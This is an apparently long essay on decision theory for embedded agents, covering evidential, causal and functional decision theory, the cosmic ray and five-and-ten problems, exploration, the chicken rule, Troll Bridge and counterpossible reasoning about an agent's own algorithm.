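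U(A) = w × EV(A) + (1 − w) × CV(A)

EV(A) is the evidential value of act A, assuming that facts beyond the agent's influence settle whether the agent does A. CV(A) is the causal value of A, assuming that such facts don't settle this. The weight w is the probability that such facts settle whether the agent does A, given that they allow A. In the arm case w is 1, so the agent keeps their arm down.

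In Newcomb's problem, the choice now depends on what the agent thinks about determinism. With a 99% accurate predictor, an agent who is certain that such facts settle their choice values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. An agent who is certain that they do not, and who thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty, values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. If w is the same for both acts, taking one box is better when w exceeds about 0.1%. An agent who thinks they are equally likely to take one box or both needs a credence in determinism of only about 0.2% to reach that weight.

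This produces an awkward jump. An agent might start out certain that the past leaves a 99% chance of one act or the other, then become certain that it leaves a 99.9% chance, then 99.99%, and so on. At every step they value two boxes slightly more. When they become certain that the past leaves no chance of the other act, the value of one box jumps to $990,000. Kment replies that the probabilities on which the values depend also change abruptly at that point, because that is when an act's being possible first implies that it will occur. This explains the jump, but someone who doubts that so small a difference should matter so much may also doubt the assumption behind it.

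Joyce defends CDT in a version of the arm case where the agent is highly confident of determinism but not certain. Joyce argues that if determinism is true, only one act is possible and the agent has no real choice, so they should deliberate as though it were false and raise their arm. Kment doubts that a choice stops being real because something determined it, and tests Joyce's reasoning with a bet. An agent who is very confident of determinism can bet on it, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, losing $1,000,000 if it is true and winning $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, they should ignore the case in which determinism is true and bet against it to win $1, even though they are very confident that this bet would lose them $1,000,000.

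Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson suggest that agents should disregard any outcome that they are certain would break a law, given the act. This handles the arm case, where winning after raising the arm would require breaking a law. Kment responds with a case in which someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising the arm now wins $1 if D is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if D is true and the coin landed tails. Either act can lead to either outcome without breaking a law, so the agent can't disregard any outcome, and the revised theory still recommends raising the arm. But an agent who raises it wins only if the coin landed heads, so she has a 40% chance of winning, while an agent who keeps it down has a 60% chance.

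Kment's theory departs from CDT in these cases because the agent doesn't know which of the facts beyond their influence obtain. In Bomb, the agent knows the fact that matters, which is that the bomb is there. They cannot affect it, and it stays there whichever act they suppose. Left therefore kills them and Right costs them $100, whatever they believe about determinism. The exception is a deterministic world in which the past and the laws also guarantee that the forecast is right. The bomb's presence would then rule out taking Left, and an agent certain of all this could not assume that Left was compatible with the facts, so the theory would not assign Left a value.

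## How can an agent evaluate an act it is almost certain not to take?

In the last case above, Kment's theory assigns no value to Left because the past and the laws rule it out. EDT likewise assigns no value to an act that an agent is certain not to perform, even if there is no predictor. An agent's own act can be as improbable as the failed forecasts discussed so far, but the agent still has to evaluate the act to reject it for a good reason.

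Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the problem with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent cares only about money, and it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To compare the bills, an EDT agent needs the probability of each outcome conditional on taking the $5, which is

P(outcome & take $5) / P(take $5) = 0/0

The agent is about to make the right choice, but the other choice has no defined value, so the agent cannot say what would be wrong with it.

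Idealised agents in decision theory are normally certain of what they will do. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a deterministic agent that knows its own program and its input also knows which act it will take. A policy can also have probability zero when the agent is unsure what it will do. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) mentions that policies for an infinite lifetime typically have probability zero. For example, if an agent thinks it equally likely to choose either of two acts each day, any particular sequence of choices has a probability of 1/2 after one day, 1/1,024 after ten days, and zero over an endless life.

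### What an agent expects of itself

Yudkowsky and Soares fill the gap in EDT by having the agent ignore any act with probability zero. An agent certain that it will take $1 when it could have $100 then takes the $1, because it has no other act to compare it with. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent certain of taking one box takes one, and an EDT agent certain of taking both takes both, so each is right about what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this point to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and conclude that an EDT agent with extreme beliefs about its acts can be made to do anything, whatever else it knows.

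Extreme beliefs can also help an EDT agent. In XOR blackmail, an agent that is certain it will not pay cannot condition on paying, so it keeps its $1,000. But somebody first has to work out the right answer and convince the agent that it will choose that answer. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's remark that a theory that needs this kind of help has no claim to being the correct theory of rational choice.

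*Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (Spohn 1977) argues that a model of an agent's decision should not contain any probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. The agent picks the act they like best, however probable it is, so these probabilities don't affect the choice. Offering the agent bets won't reveal them either. If someone offers you $50 to raise your arm, you will accept if $50 is worth the trouble, even if you had thought you were very unlikely to raise it today. Spohn admits that people say things like "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." He takes this to mean that they are unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, and he thinks the remark is out of place once they have to decide what to wear.

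The principle rules out more than it first seems to. If an event depends on the agent's act, its overall probability gives away the probability of the act. With a 99% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem, for example,

P(one box) = (P(box B is full) − 0.01) / 0.98

so an agent who thinks that box B is 50% likely to be full must also think that they are 50% likely to take one box. Under Spohn's principle, the agent should have no overall opinion about the box. They should only have opinions about what it contains given each act. Spohn prefers a model by Peter Fishburn that has a separate probability distribution for each act, which also means that nobody ever has to divide by the probability of an act.

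This avoids 0/0, but the agent still needs a source for those separate distributions. It must also ignore any evidence it has about its own future acts. An agent that has read its own program can sometimes deduce what it will do, and a person who has refused every drink for 20 years has good evidence that they will refuse the next one. Causal theorists themselves use probabilities for an agent's own acts when they say that the man in Damascus should revise his beliefs about where he will go until the two cities seem equally good.

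### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares report that defenders of EDT usually argue that nobody is completely certain what they will do. A cosmic ray might strike the agent's brain and make it take the $100. The probability of taking the $100 is therefore above zero, so the agent can condition on taking it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case in which this does not help. An agent must choose between $1 and $100, and there is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice. If the agent learns that this has happened, it must go to hospital for a $1,000 check-up.

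Suppose the EDT agent is certain that it will take $1 unless a ray strikes. Conditional on taking $100, a ray must have struck, so the agent values that act at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. It values taking $1 at $1, since no ray has struck in that case, and so it takes the $1. Its belief is correct, because it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, and it then loses $900.

A CDT agent treats the probability of a ray, r, as the same for both acts. Taking $100 is worth $100 − r × $1,000 and taking $1 is worth $1 − r × $1,000, so the $100 is better by $99. An FDT agent considers what its decision procedure should return, knowing that a ray would reverse the result. Returning "$100" is worth

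(1 − r) × $100 + r × ($1 − $1,000) = $100 − r × $1,099

and returning "$1" is worth $1 − r × $901. The FDT agent therefore takes the $100 unless rays strike at least half the time. If someone tells a CDT or FDT agent that it only ever takes $100 when a ray has struck, it takes the $100 anyway and proves them wrong.

Soares and Fallenstein had already described a similar agent, which would pay a significant sum to have itself reset if it found itself taking the best act. They argue that a missing conditional probability is only part of the problem. Even when the conditional probability exists, it reflects whatever would lead the agent to perform the act, which may have nothing to do with how good the act is.

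The error can also make an act look too good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who could pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we might guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. Similarly, someone in Bomb who is nearly sure of taking Right might think that they would take Left only if they noticed that the bomb was a dummy. The bomb is then probably harmless, conditional on their taking Left. The tickle defence does help EDT here, because the agent knows that they have not noticed any sign of a dummy.

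A defender of EDT can object that the agent in the cosmic ray problem started with unreasonable beliefs, because an agent that wants money has no good reason to be so sure of taking the smaller bill. Let d be the probability that the agent will decide on the $100 without a ray. When r and d are both small, the probability of a ray given that the agent takes the $100 is about r/(r + d). The expected hospital bill outweighs the extra $99 only if this probability is above 9.9%, so d must be less than about 9.1 times r. If rays strike once in a trillion times, the agent takes the $1 only if it starts out more than 99.999999999% sure of deciding on the $1. An agent that begins with even odds takes the $100. It can then become certain of taking the $100, and this belief is as stable and accurate as the first agent's belief that it will take the $1.

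So an agent is unlikely to fall into this trap by accident. But EDT gives an agent already in the trap no reason to leave it. The agent's belief fits everything it has done, and by EDT's standard the agent is choosing well. To call the belief unreasonable, the defender needs a further rule about what agents should expect of themselves. The obvious rule is that they should expect to take the better act, but applying it requires some other way of telling which act is better.

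### Acting at random on purpose

One such rule, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration, keeps any act from being too improbable. The agent takes each act at random with some small probability, and otherwise takes the act that seems best. Every probability conditional on an act is then defined, and an agent that faces similar choices many times can learn from experience what each act leads to.

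This corrects the agent's choice in the cosmic ray problem. Suppose that once in 1,000 times the agent tosses a coin to decide which bill to take. It then takes the $100 at random once in 2,000 times, while rays still strike once in a trillion times. Given that it takes the $100, the probability of a ray is only two in a billion and the expected hospital cost is a fraction of a cent, so the agent chooses the $100.

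The method works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a separate kind of case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent should do something else whenever it is too sure of its next act.

The result of a random act can still mislead an agent about what would happen if it did the same thing deliberately. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the applicant steals only on the rare occasions when they explore, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. Stealing then looks profitable, but an applicant who concludes this and makes a habit of stealing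 will not be hired.

Exploration goes wrong in Newcomb's problem for the same reason if the predictor can always forecast the agent's usual choice but not when it will explore. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,000,000 when it does so, and $1,001,000 on the rare occasions when it takes both at random. It concludes that taking both is better and changes its habit. The predictor then leaves box B empty. The agent now gets $1,000 when it takes both boxes and nothing when it explores by taking only box B, so it continues to conclude that taking both is better. Although it conditions on its acts, as EDT requires, it has learned from its random acts to choose as a CDT agent would.

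Exploration can also be dangerous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski points out that an agent that keeps trying every act would eventually press a button that destroys the world. In Bomb, suppose L is $10 million and an agent normally takes Right but randomly takes Left once in a million times. Its expected loss from exploring is $10, which is a million trillion times the expected loss from the predictor's mistakes under the Left policy.

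### An agent that knows whether it is exploring

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a formal test for agents that explore. The agent states what it expects to happen if it takes each act. The environment usually carries out the act with the highest expected utility by these estimates, but occasionally selects an act for exploration instead. A good agent gets a lot of utility and makes accurate estimates for the acts it ends up taking.

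The agent starts with prior probabilities that correctly describe its own behaviour. It receives an observation, which may contain useful facts about the world but also lets it infer whether it is about to explore. If it ignores the observation and conditions on each act using its prior, all its estimates are well defined, but it loses any useful facts the observation contains. If it updates on the observation and learns that it is not exploring, every act it would not normally take has probability zero again.

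Suppose one of two boxes contains $10 and the other is empty, and the agent's observation reveals which box has the money and whether this is an exploration round. An agent that ignores the observation finds the money only half the time, but one that uses all of it may become certain of its next act and be unable to evaluate the other. The agent would do best to learn where the money is without learning whether it is exploring, but a single observation can reveal both facts, so the agent would need some principle for separating them.

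A commenter under the post calls exploration "a hack" and says that good decisions should not require a trembling hand. The commenter thinks agents already have a natural source of uncertainty, because until they finish thinking they might find a good argument for any option. Another commenter asks why, then, programs that choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts nearly always explore. The first replies that those programs gain information they can use in later rounds. An agent that faces a choice once has no later rounds, and explores only so that its calculation produces a value. The post's author agrees that exploration is a hack but is happy to rely on it for now, because where the uncertainty comes from seems a separate question from how to evaluate acts.

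### The five-and-ten problem

An agent might look for proofs of what each act would lead to instead of using probabilities. This avoids dividing by zero, but an agent that knows its own choice faces a different problem.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and a very simple world, in which it receives whichever bill it takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "If the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes $10, it gets y." If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

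Two facts about logic explain why. The first is that in the formal logic the agent uses, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so an agent that can prove it will take $5 can also prove that if it takes $10, it gets nothing, or a million dollars. The second is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can also prove outright.

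Let P be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it, given enough time.
2. P makes the $5 look better, so the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true as well, simply because its "if" part is false.
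4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by examining the agent's program.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved a statement about taking the $10. The statement is true, but only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking does not help, because the agent can make this mistake once it has enough time to find the proof.

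The example of choosing between a $5 and a $10 bill is slightly rigged, since the agent takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it found about what both acts lead to, then choose the better act. If it tried short proofs first, it would quickly prove that each bill is worth its face value and take the $10. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it does not get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If we replace the simple world with a complicated one that always gives the same results, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

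Uncertainty about the world often doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still reason the same way about the case in which it does.

A commenter under *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* thinks the problem arises only because the agent uses the "if" of formal logic instead of the "if" of counterfactuals. On this view, we should expect the substitution to fail sometimes, and it is impressive that it works as often as it does. This diagnosis seems right, but it leaves open what the agent should use instead.

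### Proofs that do no harm

An agent can reduce the danger by searching in a different order. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses a version of UDT that lists possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it checks for each act whether Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the act leads to that outcome. It takes the first act with such a proof.

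This procedure can make mistakes about other agents. Suppose the acts High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the procedure to find the best act for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program does not return Medium, so it also proves that if the program returns Medium, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it picks Medium as the best act.

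When the agent applies the procedure to itself, such proofs do no harm. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some act. Then PA also proves that this act leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent stops at the top of the list. Taking the act would contradict PA's proof, so the agent must take another act that also provably leads to the best outcome. If what PA proves is true, the agent gets that outcome. So either the agent does as well as possible, or there is no act that PA proves the agent will not take.

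The procedure depends on determining whether a proof exists, which no real program can always do. It also cannot weigh risks, because the agent has no way to value a gamble about which nothing is provable. Soares and Fallenstein say that a version with probabilities would have to condition on the agent's returning an output that it does not return, which brings back the original problem of dividing by zero.

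Another way to block spurious proofs is to program the agent to immediately take any act it proves it will not take. Decision theorists call this the chicken rule. Suppose an agent with this rule proved that taking $10 would give it $0. It can also prove that taking $10 would give it $10. Together, these prove that it does not take the $10, so the rule makes it take the $10. The program's behavior is provable in PA, so PA would prove both that the agent takes the $10 and that it does not. If PA is consistent, this cannot happen, so there is no spurious proof for the agent to find.

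The chicken rule serves the same purpose for agents that reason with proofs as exploration does for agents that reason with probabilities. In one version for agents with probabilities, the agent takes any act whose probability is zero, and in another, it takes any act whose probability is below some small threshold. Both versions keep the agent from being sure of its choice, because if it were sure, it would do something else.

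### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Sam Eisenstat's results on a problem in which this threat causes trouble. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to it, or wade through the stream, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", an outcome worth −10 to the agent.

In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. The agent takes the act for which PA proves the highest utility. It seems that it could simply cross and get its 10. But PA proves that if the agent crosses, the bridge will blow up:

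1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to something better. The two results together imply that it does not cross. Since it does cross, and PA can verify this, PA is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

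The agent finds this proof and wades through the stream. Demski does not object to its staying off the bridge. PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so an agent that acts only on proofs cannot establish that the bridge is safe. The problem seems to be that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be uncertain. It also reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge.

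In a second version, the agent can take risks. It assigns probability zero to anything it can refute. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then has a lower expected utility than wading, so the agent would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

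The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the agent would lose only 0.000001 if the bridge blew up and gain 10 if it crossed safely. An agent weighing these outcomes should cross unless it is more than 99.99999% sure that the bridge will blow up. The agent in the story still wades through the stream, because it has proved that the bridge will blow up if it crosses.

Many safe crossings do not prevent the agent from later refusing to cross. Demski describes an agent that learns by exploring and gradually improves its beliefs about what is provable. It might cross the bridge safely for a long time, getting 10 on each crossing, then notice the proof and never cross again. Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that respect proofs, whereas a simple learning program that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out thinking that crossing is a good idea.

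Demski compares the problem with the smoking lesion, which has the same structure as the gum case. Inconsistency corresponds to the gene, since it would make both the agent cross and the bridge blow up. Like a simple EDT agent, the agent at the bridge evaluates an act by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

Some of Demski's commenters think the agent reasons well. As one of them explains it, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross. Another says that anyone who knew the agent's program and saw it start to cross would be right to expect an explosion. But that commenter thinks the agent itself should consider only what crossing would cause, not what crossing would reveal about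 its logic.

Demski's reply uses an example from chess. A player sees that they can force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. But they reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, so making the move would be evidence that they are a poor player and would bungle the next four moves. They therefore decide against it.

The commenter defends this kind of reasoning. A player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly avoid a plan that requires four perfect moves if their last few moves were foolish. Demski agrees that a player who has an independent reason to think a move is foolish can fairly expect more foolishness afterwards. The mistake is to expect poor play only because the move looks foolish, when it looks foolish only because the player expects poor play afterwards.

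Demski thinks one could argue that an agent that acts only on proofs has a reason, apart from the circular argument, to think crossing the bridge is foolish. It knows that it cannot prove the bridge safe, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. An agent that weighs risks could cross as a calculated gamble, and only the circular argument suggests that this is foolish. I think this makes the version with probabilities the stronger objection to EDT. Demski has defended EDT against examples like the one from chess, but says that those defences do not work here.

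Supporters of the proof-based theory have told Demski that it makes perfect sense for the agent to think it controls whether PA is consistent. If they are right, the agent has made no mistake and the troll is merely being unfair. Demski considers this the crux of the disagreement.

One commenter proposes that the agent notice that this line of thought is dangerous and stop before finishing the proof. Demski objects that an EDT agent has to complete its calculation before acting, so an agent that stops early is following some other theory, which the commenter has not specified. The proof is also short, so an agent that stopped soon enough to miss it might not have thought long enough to reach sensible conclusions about anything else.

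Without the chicken rule, the spurious proofs would return, and they are much more common than trolls. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* tries to avoid this by separating the value an agent gives to an act from what it can prove about that act. Suppose the agent values crossing at 10, and would still do so if it proved that crossing led to −10. It would then cross because it thought crossing was best, without needing the chicken rule, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof that crossing is bad fails because one step requires that only the chicken rule could make the agent cross. Since the agent never finds such a proof, its value for crossing and its conditional expectation can both be 10. Demski had not worked out a general theory that gives agents such values, and whether anyone can is a question about logical counterfactuals.

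### Probabilities that do not need dividing

Conditional probability is usually defined as a ratio, which becomes 0/0 when the condition has probability zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi independently avoided this problem in the mid-20th century by taking conditional probability as the basic notion. The philosopher Alan Hájek later argued that the ratio was never an adequate definition. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a globe. The equator has no area, so the probability that the point lies on it is zero. But if the point does lie on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half, and the ratio formula fails to give that answer.

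If conditional probabilities are basic, an agent can be certain that it will take the $10 and still give a probability of 1 to getting $5 if it takes the $5. The trouble is that the axioms equally allow it to give a probability of 1 to getting nothing. The main constraint is

P(X & A | K) = P(X | A & K) × P(A | K)

where K is what the agent knows, A is an act and X is an outcome. If P(A | K) is zero, both sides are zero whatever value P(X | A & K) has. So the agent always has an opinion about acts it will not take, but nothing makes that opinion reasonable. An agent in the cosmic ray problem could still be certain that a ray had struck if it took the $100.

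This approach is also of little use to an agent that can prove by logic alone that it won't take an act. In Popper's system, every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction. If taking the $5 contradicts the agent's own program, then conditional on taking it, the agent has probability 1 of getting $5 and also probability 1 of getting nothing.

### Trembling hands

Game theorists have a similar problem with moves that no player is supposed to make. A player's plan must include a response to such a move, and the best response may depend on what the player would believe after seeing it. In 1975, Reinhard Selten proposed imagining that every player's hand trembles, so that they make each possible move by mistake with some small probability. Every point in the game then has a positive probability of being reached, and the players can condition on having reached it. Selten's solutions are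 the plans that remain best as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson applied this idea to beliefs in 1982. In their account, a solution specifies what each player would do and believe at every point, including points the game should never reach. Each move must be best given those beliefs. The beliefs must be the limit of what the players would get by ordinary conditioning if they all made mistakes, as those mistakes become ever rarer.

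These limits can depend heavily on which mistakes are more common. Suppose Ann can stay outside a building and collect $5, or enter through a red or blue door. If she enters, Ben learns that she is inside but not which door she used. He guesses which door it was and wins $1 if he is right. Ann gets $10 if he guesses blue and nothing if he guesses red, whichever door she used.

Suppose Ann plans to stay outside, but enters by the red door by mistake once in 1,000 times and by the blue door once in a million. If Ben finds her inside, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that she used the red door, so he guesses red. Ann would get nothing by entering, so staying outside is her best choice. Now let the mistakes become rarer, with the probability of the blue mistake always the square of the red one's. If the red mistake happens once in a million times, the blue one happens once in a trillion, and the odds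 rise to a million to 1. In the limit, Ann never enters by mistake, and Ben is certain that if she did enter, she used the red door.

If we swap the two probabilities, Ben becomes certain that she used the blue door and guesses blue. Ann would then get $10 by entering, so staying outside is no longer her best choice. Both mistakes become as rare as we like in either case, but her decision depends on which is rarer. Roger Myerson suggested in 1978 that players should be much less likely to make a mistake that loses them more. His rule would settle many games, but in this one Ann loses the same amount by using either door.

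The cosmic ray problem works in the same way. An agent that plans to take $1 might end up taking $100 because a ray struck it or because it changed its mind. If changes of mind are much rarer than rays, taking $100 almost certainly means a hospital bill, so the EDT agent takes $1. If rays are much rarer, it takes $100. If the two are equally likely, the expected hospital bill is $500, and the agent still takes $1. Exploration helps because it makes harmless deviations far more common than rays. To apply Myerson's suggestion, the agent would already have to know whether taking the $100 was a mistake, so the suggestion does not help here.

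## Can "if my algorithm had chosen otherwise" be given a precise meaning?

FDT's case for taking Left in Bomb relies on the counterpossible that if the agent's decision procedure returned Left, the predictor's simulation would have returned Left too, even if the procedure in fact returns Right. If nobody can say what would follow from that impossible supposition, the comparison that favours Left has no definite meaning, however reliable the predictor is.

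### A graph that comes with the problem

Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT's rule with an operator that takes a mathematical statement and revises the agent's probabilities to what they would be if the statement were true. They then say it is unclear how to define this operator, and use a graph instead. Some nodes in the graph stand for physical facts, such as what a box contains, and others for the output of a function on a given input. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. The agent receives the graph as input, along with its probabilities.

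In Bomb, one node is F(bomb), the output of the agent's procedure on seeing a bomb. Arrows run from F(bomb) to the forecast, from the forecast to the contents of Left, and from the contents to what the agent sees. To evaluate Left, the agent sets F(bomb) to Left and recalculates everything downstream. The forecast is then Left with probability 1 − e, so the box is very probably empty and the agent takes it without paying. Nodes that are not downstream, such as the one for whether the predictor makes a mistake, do not change. A CDT agent does the same with a causal graph, but sets the node for the physical act.

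The agent's model must contain a variable for the output of the procedure that is using the model. This is harmless because the agent can include a variable without knowing its value, and a theorem Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that describe themselves.

The modeler's choice of graph determines what FDT recommends. The smoking lesion problem, like the gum case, replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem with a hidden bodily condition. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT and CDT agents can reuse their models of Newcomb's problem for this problem by changing the labels. An FDT agent needs a new graph, because its decision procedure has an arrow to the predictor's forecast but not to cancer. With the arrows drawn this way, FDT recommends taking one box and smoking.

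Judea Pearl has explained how to construct a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has explained how to do the same for subjunctive dependence, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Experimenters find causal arrows by varying one thing and watching what else changes, but they cannot vary what a fixed function returns for a fixed input.

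One informal suggestion is to draw an arrow from one mathematical fact to another if the first is the reason for the second. For example, if 2 divided 17, then 17 would not be prime, but if 17 were not prime, it wouldn't seem to follow that 2 + 2 was not 4. But most facts have several proofs. Someone could derive 7336 − 1048 = 6288 from 6288 + 1048 = 7336, or the other way round, so it is unclear which way the arrow should point.

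### Supposing a different agent

An agent might try to avoid the problem by asking, "What if I used a different decision procedure?" This looks like an ordinary supposition, since people can use different procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent works out how well it would do with each procedure on a list, then imitates the best one.

In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor forecast the output of the agent's actual procedure. If the agent imagines using another procedure but leaves the forecast unchanged, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, as it does under CDT. To make the forecast match, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts the actual procedure treats it as if it behaved like the other one. That requires an account of what would happen if the actual procedure had a different output, and the variant was supposed to avoid needing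 one.

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. An agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes Left here", which is true of some possible agents. Yudkowsky and Soares instead hold fixed that the agent follows FDT, and Schwarz finds no reason for this in their paper.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* has tools that can make Schwarz's suggestion precise. It describes a population of agents with a set of equations, one for each variable, and one variable is the decision theory that an agent follows. To suppose that an agent follows a different theory, we delete the equation for that variable and substitute the new theory wherever the variable appears in the other equations. If the equation for the forecast contains the agent's theory, the forecast changes too, and we don't have to suppose that any false statement of arithmetic is true.

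This may be all FDT needs for Bomb, because the predictor examined this particular agent and would have found something else if the agent had been a different kind of person. It would also remove the odd advice in Schwarz's case about having a child, since a person's own disposition has no effect on what their father chose.

However, it would not cover everything Yudkowsky and Soares want. They imagine humans and aliens independently arriving at the same decision theory. If one human had been a different kind of agent, the aliens would still have acted as they did. But an FDT agent supposes that the shared procedure has a different output, so that humans and aliens both act differently, which no difference in one person's character could cause.

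### Reasoning from false mathematics

To prove there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In arguments like this, Schwarz notes, they accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, however absurd B is. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, it is true that the box would be empty if the agent's procedure returned Left, but it is equally true that the box would contain a bomb, or a round square.

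Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. People seem to handle such questions quite well, which is some evidence that a method exists. But unlike a mathematician exploring an open conjecture, an FDT agent may have to reason from a claim that it can already refute.

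Logicians have their own debate about counterpossibles. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate it with two claims about what would have happened if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, which is impossible. One is that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, and the other is that we would have been surprised. Both are true on the standard theories of Stalnaker and Lewis. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, defend this result, which keeps the logic strong. Others say the first claim is false and evaluate such claims using "impossible worlds", in which impossible things are true.

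Huang and Wen divide impossible worlds into two kinds. Worlds of the first kind violate a necessary truth about the nature of things but still obey classical logic, so we can reason about them as usual. For example, if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal. Logic itself fails in worlds of the second kind, where a model can assign truth values to statements in any way, so "A" can be true while "A or B" is false.

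This blocks the inference to round squares, but an FDT agent can't use it to work out what would be in the box. If a world keeps the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of the agent's procedure, a different output contradicts them, so logic must fail there and the box could contain anything. If the world obeys logic, it must lack one of the axioms or contain a different procedure, and Huang and Wen's rules don't determine which. Their models also include a function that selects the relevant worlds for each supposition, but this function, like FDT's graph, has to be supplied separately. Soares and Fallenstein had already asked which laws of logic fail when an algorithm returns something it doesn't in fact return, and how the failure affects other statements, but they weren't sure these questions were meaningful.

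In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of physics depend on mathematics, so he pictures a world with no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value in it. A world in which FDT gave a different output would be just as bad, so considering it is of little use to an agent comparing two boxes.

One reply to this is in the FDT paper, where Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which need not correspond to possible worlds. The agent changes one node and recalculates the nodes downstream, without asking what would happen to electrons. This answers MacAskill only because the graph has no arrow from the agent's procedure to the electrons, so the strength of the reply depends on how good our reasons are for leaving that arrow out.

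Schwarz also doubts that the revised probabilities would be coherent. An agent who supposes that their procedure returns Left presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms and the definition of the procedure together entail that it returns Right. So the agent gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something that follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is covered by a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected utility theory from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz disagrees, because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when the agent supposes something.

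One could answer that all reasoners with limited time are incoherent in this way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require the person to be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody meets that standard, yet nobody thinks the person should stop using probabilities. But this person can remove the incoherence by computing the digit, whereas an FDT agent has to go on supposing the false output even after computing the true one.

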